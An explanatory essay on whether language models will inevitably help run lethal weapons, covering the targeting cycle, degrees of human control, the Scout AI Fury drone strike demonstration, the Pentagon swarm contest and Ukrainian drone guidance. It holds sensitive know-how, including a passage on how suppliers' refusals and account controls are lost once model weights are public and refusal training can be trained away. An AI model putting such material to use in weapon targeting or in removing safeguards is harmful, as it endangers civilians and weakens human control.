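# Connecting AI systems to weapons: whether it is only a matter of time, and what would slow it

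## The claim that it is only a matter of time

Armed forces have built automatic functions into weapons for decades. In the last few years they have also started using language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and often images, until they can answer or act on instructions in ordinary language. In November 2024 the software company Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto the US government's classified networks. Claude later supplied the language functions of the Pentagon's main targeting software, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

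Many people who follow military AI conclude that language models will sooner or later help to run weapons that kill, whatever anyone does about it. If so, campaigning for a ban wastes effort that could go into making the weapons more accurate and their operators better prepared. But repeating the prediction may also help to bring it about, even if it is wrong now. Whether it is right depends largely on what "help to run" means, and defining that requires knowing how an armed force gets from an unconfirmed report about an enemy to an attack.

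### One strike, step by step

What soldiers call the kill chain, or the targeting cycle, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the American invasion of Iraq. At about two in the afternoon on 7 April 2003, somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by three o'clock its bombs had left a large crater.

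The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for this work, *JP 3-60* (2018), describes each step. To find a target, staff detect something that deserves a closer look, here a man who might be the Iraqi president. To fix it, they point sensors at the spot, confirm who or what is there, locate it precisely enough for a weapon and estimate how long the chance to strike will last. They then track it so that they do not lose it while others deliberate. In the "target" step, they choose a weapon and an aircraft, check the restrictions and weigh the risks, and someone with the authority decides. The "engage" step consists of the order and the strike. Afterwards, staff assess the damage and may recommend a second attack. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs do not allow a numerical or mechanical procedure alone to settle the decision.

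About 48 minutes of the hour in Baghdad passed before the bomber turned, and about 12 passed after. Most of the hour went to gathering information, checking it and deciding, which is the part software can shorten. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour American cycle for air strikes that planners prepare in advance. The Baghdad strike did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom American soldiers captured alive eight months later, and a faster cycle would not have helped if the sighting was wrong.

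A language model could enter this sequence at several points. Its most modest job would be to summarise reports of sightings, intercepted calls and old files in a draft briefing on where the man might be. CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that American forces on deployment were using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis by April 2025. A model could also propose targets. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Pentagon's Maven programme, has described language models that take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and look for patterns over time. A model could also draw up plans. In a demonstration published by Palantir in 2023 and described by CSIS, an analyst asks an assistant for possible courses of action, then pushes parts of the plan forward from the same screen.

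In all of these jobs the software advises a person, and such software is usually called a decision-support system. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over several steps by issuing commands to software or machines, so in the Baghdad case it would send the drones to the neighbourhood itself. In 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize challenge for swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. An on-board model runs on the weapon or vehicle and keeps working when the enemy has cut the radio link.

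A large AI model can influence a killing even when it runs far from the weapon. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small image recogniser on a cheap computer for split-second judgments, while the heavier computing happens in distant data centres. However, an objection to one of these uses may not apply to another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and would like the word "AI" to disappear from the debate as far as possible, so that people have to name the system they mean.

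### What is new about a language model

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that some weapons can choose and attack targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. They include Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles; the Aegis ship defence system; the Patriot air defence battery; and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and hunts for radars. None of them needs a language model. In the 1980s, Patriot and Aegis ran on what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call expert systems, meaning rules that engineers wrote down. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, works from very little input, such as radar readings of an object's direction and speed, and produces very little output.

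Nobody writes the rules for the image recognisers in drones, which learn from example pictures what a tank looks like, but their job is still narrow. A language model learns from web pages, books, computer code and much else, and it will attempt nearly any task that somebody can put into words. This breadth makes it attractive but also very hard to test. Nobody can list the conditions under which a model that takes orders in free text would fire, as an engineer can for Phalanx. Transformer notes that there is no foolproof way to predict what general models will be good or bad at on a battlefield.

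So Phalanx is a weaker precedent than it looks. It shows that navies will let a machine fire without a human approving each shot when the target is a missile, the surrounding sea is mostly empty and a human would be too slow. Forty years of ship defence guns are little evidence of whether navies would let a general-purpose model choose among people in a town.

### Degrees of human control

Military writers classify weapons by how much control a person has over their attacks. With a person in the loop, each attack needs that person's approval. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while that person watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) says the predominant view defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human input once someone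 has activated it.

The line between weapons with a human on the loop and those with a human out of it is unclear. A sentry gun shoots at whatever moves in its sector, but its commander can switch it off. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the sentry gun as out of the loop, along with Phalanx and Iron Dome, because human reactions are far too slow to matter, and treats the difference between the two categories as one of degree. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde remarks that even a landmine is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says in the same article that AI adds the ability to pick a target nobody determined beforehand and adapt to the surroundings. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes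 that there is still no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Keeping a person in the loop is also less of a guarantee than it sounds, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and examine its role in accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's subsequent work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, attributes the deaths to a complex mix of human and machine failures.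 *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) is harsher, and calls it a design failure to give somebody the sole job of approving what a machine proposes, since attention drifts and skill decays when the job is mostly doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful, and think training, design and procedure can reduce the bias.

### Three readings of the claim

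With these distinctions in hand, "it is only a matter of time" turns out to be three claims of very different strength.

1. A language model takes part in lethal action, at any step of the targeting cycle.
2. A language model selects and attacks targets without a person's approval of each one.
3. A language model holds the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the retired US general David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Automation bias blurs this distinction in practice. An officer who approves a proposed target every minute with little scrutiny is formally in the loop, but the model does most of the selecting.

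Evidence for one reading of the claim does not establish the next. A military staff that lets a model summarise reports has not agreed to let it fire weapons. A nuclear warning system can use AI while people keep the launch decision, so the use of AI in nuclear systems, which some people call inevitable, does not amount to the third reading. Even within the second reading, a drone that picks its own target by image recognition shows that an army will give up approval of each target, but not that it will let a language model choose the targets.

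### The argument in four premises

The case for inevitability usually arrives compressed into a sentence. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The technology is available.
2. It brings a military advantage.
3. Rivals will use it.
4. No restraint holds everywhere.

"Available" means something different for each reading. A commercial chatbot on a secure network is enough to summarise reports. An on-board model that picks targets has to fit on the weapon's own computer and stay reliable among smoke, decoys and civilians. Successful field trials in such conditions would support the premise. So would capable open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the maker then loses control over their use. The use of ordinary electronics in weapons already supports it. A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 contained an Nvidia chip that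 was not designed for military use, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). Models that fail as soon as the surroundings differ from their training would count against the premise, as would more practical obstacles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how decision-support software might help with ammunition supply and the planning of air missions, and concluded that the main difficulty was getting access to the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

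The best-known figure for military advantage comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people with the Maven software did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Claude arrived on classified networks two years after the 2022 figure, which therefore reflects the benefits of image recognition and of having all the data on one map, not what a language model adds. Jamming is a separate argument for military advantage, since a jammer cannot cut off a drone that needs no radio link. Evidence that the extra speed goes into hitting the wrong things would refute the claim of an advantage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, thinks this is happening. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. Settling this would require error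 rates with and without the model for the same kind of target. Armed forces tend to publish counts of targets struck, which do not help much.

The third premise, that rivals will go ahead anyway, is the one officials cite first. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one of them as telling the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the ...". This reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had armed. Captured weapons, procurement papers and observed tests would be proper evidence that rivals are going ahead, but much of what people offer is weaker. The retired US general Ross Coffman, for example, told Task & Purpose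 that America's adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when their sensors detect movement, but that describes a sentry gun, which doesn't need a language model.

The dilemma also assumes the second premise. If the weapon is unreliable, a state has no reason to field it just because a rival has. Mutual restraint can also be stable when states interact repeatedly and can check on each other. But checking is difficult here, because a weapon that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of software.

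The remaining premise, the fourth, is about restraint, which includes treaties, national rules, suppliers who refuse, safety certification and commanders who distrust the product. As stated, the premise is true if even one government or militia ignores a rule, and almost no law in any field is obeyed by everyone. A more useful version would say that no restraint changes much. Evidence could refute that version, such as a weapon that states could have built but mostly did not, or one that they confined to a few uses for decades.

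### From "someone, some day" to "routinely and soon"

If true, the four premises imply only that someone will connect an AI system to a weapon at some point. People usually conclude that armed forces will do so routinely and soon, but the premises don't establish how many forces will do it, how often, against whom or in which decade.

The claim that something is "only a matter of time" is consistent with very different waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 2 per cent chance that some armed force first lets a language model attack people without approval of each target. If the chance stays constant and the years are independent, the probability that it has happened within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 per cent after ten years and 87 per cent after a hundred. If a restraint halved the yearly chance to 1 per cent, those figures would fall to 10 and 63 per cent, and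 the average wait would grow from 50 years to 100. The claim is true in both cases, because the probability approaches 100 per cent in each, but most people would care a great deal which one they lived in. The real chance is surely not constant. It probably rises as models improve and could drop after a scandal, which makes the claim even less informative.

A weapon's first use can also come long before its routine use. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten drones found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves after losing their communications link, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Even if he is right, ten is a tiny fraction of the drones in the war, for which Ukraine ordered two hundred thousand in 2023 alone.

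So a restraint can succeed even if it doesn't prevent first use. The harm from a weapon depends on how many there are, where armies use them and how well they have been tested. A rule that delays a practice for fifteen years allows time to test the weapons and develop law, and a rule that confines it to missiles over open sea keeps it away from people. Someone who thinks the weapons will save lives will see the delay as harmful, but whether the restraint is a good idea is a separate question from whether it works.

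### Who calls it inevitable, and who does not

T. X. Hammes makes the case with the fewest reservations in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). He argues that autonomous weapons are inevitable and have already existed for decades. The United States has had them since at least 1979, when it fielded a sea mine that released a torpedo once its sensors confirmed a target. In his view, many of the circling drones now in service would need only a software upgrade to become autonomous, and jamming in Ukraine pushes both sides to install it. He reviews bans from a medieval pope's prohibition of the crossbow to the naval treaty signed in Washington after the First World War, and finds that they only briefly slowed weapons that were effective and affordable. He concludes that democracies have a duty to build autonomous weapons.

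Others share the forecast but draw a different lesson. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) argue that because the integration of AI into armed forces is inevitable, it needs strong legal and ethical governance. The writer in Help Net Security thinks autonomous weapons will almost certainly be part of future wars and wants an enforceable red line against their use on civilians. According to Transformer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US military all seem to regard fully autonomous weapons as inevitable, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. Accepting that these weapons are inevitable therefore settles less than either side tends to assume, because people who accept it can still disagree about timing, targets and testing.

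Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. Writing on the blog Duck of Minerva around the time of a 2014 experts' meeting in Geneva, she was responding to Michael Horowitz, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, scholars who in her account treat resistance as futile. She points out that states have given up weapons with clear military uses before they had spread, including the expanding "dum-dum" bullet, which the Hague conference banned in 1899, and the blinding laser. No military technology is inevitable, she concludes, and what happens depends on political will. The more than 1,000 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 assumed the same when they wrote that humanity could still choose whether to start an arms race. That summer, Popular Science ran an article headlined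 *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. Eleven years later there is no such ban, which is a reason to be wary of claims of inevitability from either side.

Hammes and Carpenter disagree less than their tone suggests. Hammes says that bans fail against weapons that give a decisive advantage, while Carpenter says that states sometimes give up useful weapons. They can both be right if dum-dum bullets and lasers were useful but not decisive. A reader commenting on Carpenter's post made roughly this objection, saying that autonomous weapons have so much more tactical value that the analogy may not help. Another reader doubted the laser example because the protocol covers only lasers designed specifically to blind, and the Pentagon was content to sign it. If these readers are right, Carpenter's examples show that states will give up a weapon when they lose little by doing so, and the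 disagreement is about how much they would lose by keeping a person in charge of each attack.

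## Language-model agents direct an armed drone in California

In February 2026 Scout AI, a startup in Sunnyvale, California, released a video in which a ground vehicle and several drones find a truck and blow it up after receiving one short order. Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded the company in 2024 to build software for unmanned military vehicles, and they call their system Fury. The video is relevant to the first premise of the argument for inevitability, that the technology is available, because a language model planned the attack and sent the vehicles their instructions.

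### From an order to an explosion

*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, by Jacobs, retells WIRED's report of a test in which AI agents were ordered to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, turned the order into a plan and assigned tasks to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and the drones it carried. These smaller models were also agents, and they sent their own commands to the ordinary software that drives the wheels and keeps a drone in the air. Within minutes the ground vehicle had reached its waypoint and released the drones, and one drone flew into the truck and detonated the explosive it was carrying.

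According to Scout AI's own announcement (2026), Fury reads a vehicle's documentation and the list of commands the vehicle accepts. It then writes instructions in that vehicle's format, as a block of labelled fields, and leaves the manufacturer's flight controller unchanged. A language model can therefore direct a drone whose maker knows nothing about language models.

Fury is a vision-language-action model. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that such a model receives video of a robot's surroundings and an instruction in words, and produces commands for the robot. Developers make one by taking a model that already handles text and pictures and training it further on recordings that pair spoken or written instructions with camera footage and the robot's movements. Otis compares this to recruiting an eighteen-year-old whose general education somebody else has already paid for.

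### What the commander approved

According to Scout AI's announcement, the commander stated the objective, Fury built a plan, and the commander approved it before anything moved. Fury then assigned the tasks and adjusted them. When one drone identified the truck, it redirected the other vehicles and arranged the remaining steps by itself, "all while keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision". The announcement mentions no second approval between the drone's identification of the truck and the explosion, and Jacobs writes that the system carried out the final sequence without real-time human intervention.

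A person therefore approved the attack once, at the start, and watched from then on. Military writers usually call this a person on the loop, provided the watcher can stop the drone. Scout AI implies that the watcher could, but does not describe how. In April, when it announced a round of investment, Scout AI (2026) called the demonstration "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". This describes the same sequence of events as the February wording, which would reassure someone worried about human control, but in terms that would appeal to an investor.

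The test fits the first reading of the claim, that a language model takes part in lethal action, except that the target was a truck rather than a person. It is harder to say whether the test fits the second reading, in which the model selects and attacks targets without a human approving each one. A human chose the truck by describing it and approved a plan to destroy it, but Fury then matched the description to an object in a camera image, and nobody checked the match.

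The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the startup Neros, whose Archer drone flies itself to a target that its operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). In California, the commander instead approved a sentence describing the target, so if a second blue truck had been parked nearby, the approval would have covered either truck.

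The vaguer the description of a target, the more the model decides what to attack. It has little choice if told to attack "the blue truck east of the airfield", but makes nearly all of the selection if told to attack "any enemy tank in this valley". Scout AI is working on the vaguer kind as well. TechCrunch's *Coby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models* describes a planned mission in which drones search an area for hidden tanks and attack them, possibly with no human intervention. Jay Adams, the retired Army captain who runs the company's field operations, told TechCrunch that customers can restrict the drones to one area, or have them wait for a human to confirm each target. If so, whether Fury falls under the second reading depends on a setting the customer controls.

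Promotional footage is a poor guide to these details. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon filmed an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a "leader" drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The video's narrator said the leader would identify what to hit. The contractor, Auterion, later told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026).

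### One truck is a small sample

Scout AI chose the ground, the target and the footage. The company's announcement that it used real hardware and no scripted control makes the video more informative, but the announcement omits how many attempts the video took. Even if the first attempt succeeded, one success is little evidence of reliability, because a system that works only 5 per cent of the time can still succeed on its first try. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system works at least 95 per cent of the time, a tester needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

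Even fifty-nine tests with blue trucks would not settle the matter unless the conditions resembled those of a war. Neither Scout AI nor Jacobs mentions any jamming, decoys, smoke or bystanders. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes how the Soviet army trained dogs in the Second World War to run under tanks with explosives on their backs. The dogs were trained with Soviet tanks, and their first use in combat ended disastrously. A model that learns from pictures can also fail when the targets in combat differ from those in its training. In a populated place, the most important error is an attack on the wrong vehicle, and a test with only one vehicle to attack cannot measure how often that happens.

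Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars Carpenter was answering in 2014 and later a Pentagon official, takes a middle position in Jacobs's article. He thinks the United States has to use AI militarily to stay competitive, but also that it is difficult to verify that models like these behave reliably and securely. These two views conflict more than he perhaps acknowledges, because competitive pressure is a reason to field a system before anyone has finished verifying it.

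Scout AI estimated in early 2026 that its model, Fury, needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. That April, a TechCrunch reporter rode in a four-wheeled vehicle that Fury was driving at the company's training range. It kept to the right on wide trails and to the middle on narrow ones, as its human trainers did, but slowed abruptly several times on a 6.5-kilometre loop when it became confused. It was not yet ready to leave the trails. According to TechCrunch, no company had yet deployed a vision-language-action model in a real operation. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Rinaldi, who supervises Scout AI's work for the Army Applications Laboratory, thinks the models are promising for recognising threats but expects little automated targeting outside constrained environments in the near term.

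Investors are more confident. Scout AI raised $15 million in its first round in 2025 and $100 million in April 2026. The later round was about nine times the $11 million in Pentagon contracts the company had won by then. The funding reflects investors' expectations of what armies will buy, which may be wrong.

The most likely route into service is through the Army's 1st Cavalry Division, which is testing technology from Scout AI and 19 other companies during training at Fort Hood in Texas. When the division next deploys, in 2027, it should take the products that work well in training. Scout AI expects its first sale to be Ox, a package of command software and rugged computers that lets a soldier direct several drones and ground vehicles in ordinary language. Company executives and military technologists expect the first ground vehicles to carry water and ammunition. If this schedule holds,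 a model may well be giving orders to American military vehicles in the field within a year or two, mostly to deliver supplies.

### Why the language model does not steer

A drone flying at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, covers 50 metres while it waits two seconds for a reply. When the drone is five kilometres from the truck and the question is which side to approach from, the delay doesn't matter. When it is a hundred metres away, it covers half the remaining distance before the reply arrives, and the truck may have moved. Keeping the drone level requires much faster responses. A flight controller that adjusts the motors 400 times a second lets the drone travel about six centimetres between corrections, and no large language model replies at anything like that rate.

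Language models are slow because they write one word or fragment at a time, and in the simplest design the computer has to read every parameter for each fragment. Ten billion parameters stored at 4 bits each take up 5 gigabytes. If the drone carries a small computer that can read 100 gigabytes a second from its memory, it can produce at most 20 fragments a second, so an instruction of 40 fragments takes at least two seconds. A model of 100 billion parameters stored the same way takes up 50 gigabytes, and the same computer, if it had room for the model, would need at least 20 seconds. Developers commonly train models at 16 bits per parameter, and rounding the parameters down to 4 bits saves three-quarters of the space but loses some accuracy.

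This is why Fury has layers. The large model plans the mission, which can take seconds or minutes. Smaller models interpret the camera images and choose the next manoeuvre, and conventional software, which is fast and predictable, flies the drone.

It also gives a rough rule for when a model has to be on board. The model can run in a data centre if a delay of a few seconds is acceptable and the link is reliable, as when summarising intelligence, proposing targets or planning a mission before launch. After launch, neither condition can be relied on. DroneDJ (2026) notes that interference and limited bandwidth on a battlefield force each drone in a swarm to carry considerable processing power of its own.

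The investment research site Sacra reports that Fury's large model can run in a secure cloud or on a computer at the site with no outside connection, while the small models run on the vehicles. Scout AI is also developing what it calls a "quarterback", a larger aircraft that flies with a group of attack drones and carries the computing power they lack.

If the enemy jams the link halfway through a mission, the small models can carry on with the plan they have, but they can't get a better one from the large model or approval from the commander. A drone that still needs approval then has to abandon the attack, which gives an army a reason to get approval before take-off, as Scout AI did.

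### A prize for commanding swarms by voice

The Pentagon is running a $100 million prize challenge for much the same product. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced it on 13 January. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is running the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They want an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken or written intentions into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles, partly to save labour. As Breaking Defense explains, each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the simplest tasks, and the orchestrator would let one soldier without special training direct many.

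Companies had twelve days to apply, and those selected had to be ready to begin testing within ten days of being notified. The contest runs for six months in five phases, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. It begins with software and moves on to real-world trials, and the later phases include finding and engaging targets.

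Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were uneasy about generative AI in weapons, and wanted it only to translate commands, not to control how the drones behave. Those two roles are hard to separate in one of the sample commands in the contest guidance, which tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". When a boat approaches the line, software has to judge whether it is a threat. The language model has only translated the command if a separate image recogniser with a fixed list of enemy vessels makes that judgement, but if the language model also interprets the pictures, it is choosing what to respond to. The operator may see no difference between the two arrangements.

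The guidance covers part of this problem. It requires the orchestrator to work over an intermittent connection and says it may eventually have to run without any cloud. It also tells companies to show operators when they are out of contact, with the aim of "preventing false assumptions of control".

The big AI companies have set different limits on their involvement. OpenAI is taking part through two defence contractors, and its technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions, not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are reportedly working on the entire project, though their owner, Elon Musk, signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During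 Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

Google passed the first selection but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The Pentagon had other applicants to build the orchestrator, so the contest continued. Bloomberg's report, from late April, appears to be the latest public news of the contest. The six months should have ended by late summer 2026, but no winner seems to be publicly known.

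### What a supplier can switch off

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a hobbyist who had connected ChatGPT to a motorised gun turret and was directing it by voice. The episode shows that a private person with some engineering skill can build such a device without an army or a defence contract. It also shows that a supplier can enforce limits on how its model is used. OpenAI could stop him because the model ran on its computers and every order to the gun depended on that service.

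If the hobbyist had used an open-weight model, its parameters would have been on his own machine. Ten billion parameters at 4 bits each fit in the memory of a decent gaming computer. The model's developer would not have known about the turret, and could have done nothing about it even if it had known. Firearms laws would still have applied to the hobbyist, but the police would have had to find the turret before they could enforce them.

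A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, and customers cannot easily undo that training. Once the parameters are public, anyone with the skill and some computing power can train the refusals away. A licence may still forbid use in weapons, which would probably deter a large contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect but is unlikely to deter a militia.

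The need for on-board models further weakens suppliers' control, even without open weights. A supplier that delivers a closed model to run on a drone has handed over the parameters and can no longer switch the model off in mid-flight. It can refuse to deliver the model or withhold the next version, but it must decide before it knows how the customer will use the weapon. Suppliers' terms therefore have the most force over planning software in data centres and the least over the weapon itself.

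Otis complained to TechCrunch that no AI company was willing to run agents on one-way attack drones or missile systems, but he builds Fury on existing language models, under agreements with what he calls "very well known hyperscalers" (operators of giant data centres). He would not name the models or say whether any are open-weight, so it is unclear whether a supplier has agreed to this use or Scout AI has found a way round those that object. The company plans to train its own model from scratch, and its founders expect to spend much of their capital on training and computing.

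Refusal has not stopped Scout AI, though it may have made the work slower and more expensive. Any delay depends on how far the models it can get lag behind the ones it can't, and on whether that gap matters for the job. Last year's model may be good enough to find a blue truck in open country, but the lag could matter much more for a harder task, such as telling a soldier from a farmer with a shovel.

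## Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Scout AI has not reported any attempt to jam its drones in California. In Ukraine, jamming is a constant threat and the main reason both armies have moved work from pilots to software. The war also offers the best evidence on the second premise, that autonomy brings a military advantage, because crews have flown drones with and without autonomy against the same enemy.

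### The last few hundred metres

The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot wears goggles showing the drone's camera view and steers it into the target by radio from up to ten kilometres away. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that during his six months on an FPV team in the Donbas, enemy jamming brought down drones on 31 per cent of the team's sorties, and its own side mistakenly jammed another 3 per cent.

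A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. The noise is strongest near the jammer, which usually sits beside whatever it protects, and the pilot's signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, reports that portable Russian jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cover that distance, long enough to miss a moving lorry if nothing is steering it.

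Terminal guidance gets the drone through those seconds. The pilot flies by radio until the target is in view, places a cursor on it and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target from one camera frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the radio link is lost. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics calls this "pixel lock". Its module, Underdog, could at first guide a drone over the final 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 over the final 2,000, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

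The longer range lets the pilot commit to the attack while the drone is still well outside the jammed area, but it also leaves more time for the scene to change. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 400 metres in 20 seconds and 2,000 metres in 100. The pilot can call off the attack while the link lasts, but once jamming cuts it, he can't stop the drone if an ambulance pulls up beside the target he approved.

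Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. Jajcay says ten kilometres of cable roughly doubles a drone's price, and that the cable snags on obstacles and keeps the drone from circling. Another option is to relay the signal, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces use cheap Molniya drones for this.

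### The Bumblebee and the small swarm

The Bumblebee is a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew used one against warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot, Lipa, pointed the Bumblebee's camera at a building, and his navigator checked the picture against a map and confirmed the target. Lipa then handed control to the drone, which lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. According to The New York Times, it was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

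In its sales pamphlet, which is hardly a neutral source, the manufacturer claims more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025 and a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent (DroneXL, 2026).

Software from the American startup Swarmer automates the choice of which drone attacks and when. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. An operator sets a zone to search and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video. The drones then set the order of attack based on their distance to the target, remaining battery power and remaining bombs. They continue until the software registers the target as destroyed. The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit only once a minute, so an order to stop may arrive too late.

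Swarmer has tested the software with up to 25 drones. A typical deployment uses three drones and a crew of three people, so the software does not yet save much labour.

### Hit rates, costs and numbers

The most quoted figures come from Bondar, whose interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those with terminal guidance. Jajcay's team, which flew ordinary drones, hit its target on 43 per cent of sorties, but the figure drops to between 20 and 30 per cent if he includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. The benefit of guidance therefore depends a good deal on what counts as an attempt. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same crews attack the same kinds of target with and without guidance.

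A Ukrainian captain who brings new technology into his brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. He and Bondar's interviewees can both be right if the software does better than a skilled pilot only after the link fails.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the government's first large test under a single scenario, held in September 2026. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by scoring two hits in at most three attempts. The result is encouraging, but the bar was not high, since a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would pass half the time.

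Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500, and Bondar reports that a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. Suppose a $500 drone hits 20 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs $2,500. If a $100 module raises the hit rate to 50 per cent, each hit costs $1,200. In this example, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate above 24 per cent. But a crew that already hits 43 per cent of the time spends about $1,160 per hit without the module, so using it to reach 50 per cent would save nothing. The economic case is strongest where pilots are inexperienced or jamming is heavy. This comparison covers only drones, which may not be the right weapon. Jajcay could not remember a target beyond the range of mortars, whose shells cost less than $100.

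Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and good pilots take months to train. The basic course lasts about five weeks, according to Jajcay, whereas Bondar's interviewees say soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance lets the army choose crews from many more people, though it doesn't make the crews smaller, as Lipa still had a navigator beside him. Bondar also reports that a target often takes one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine ordinary ones.

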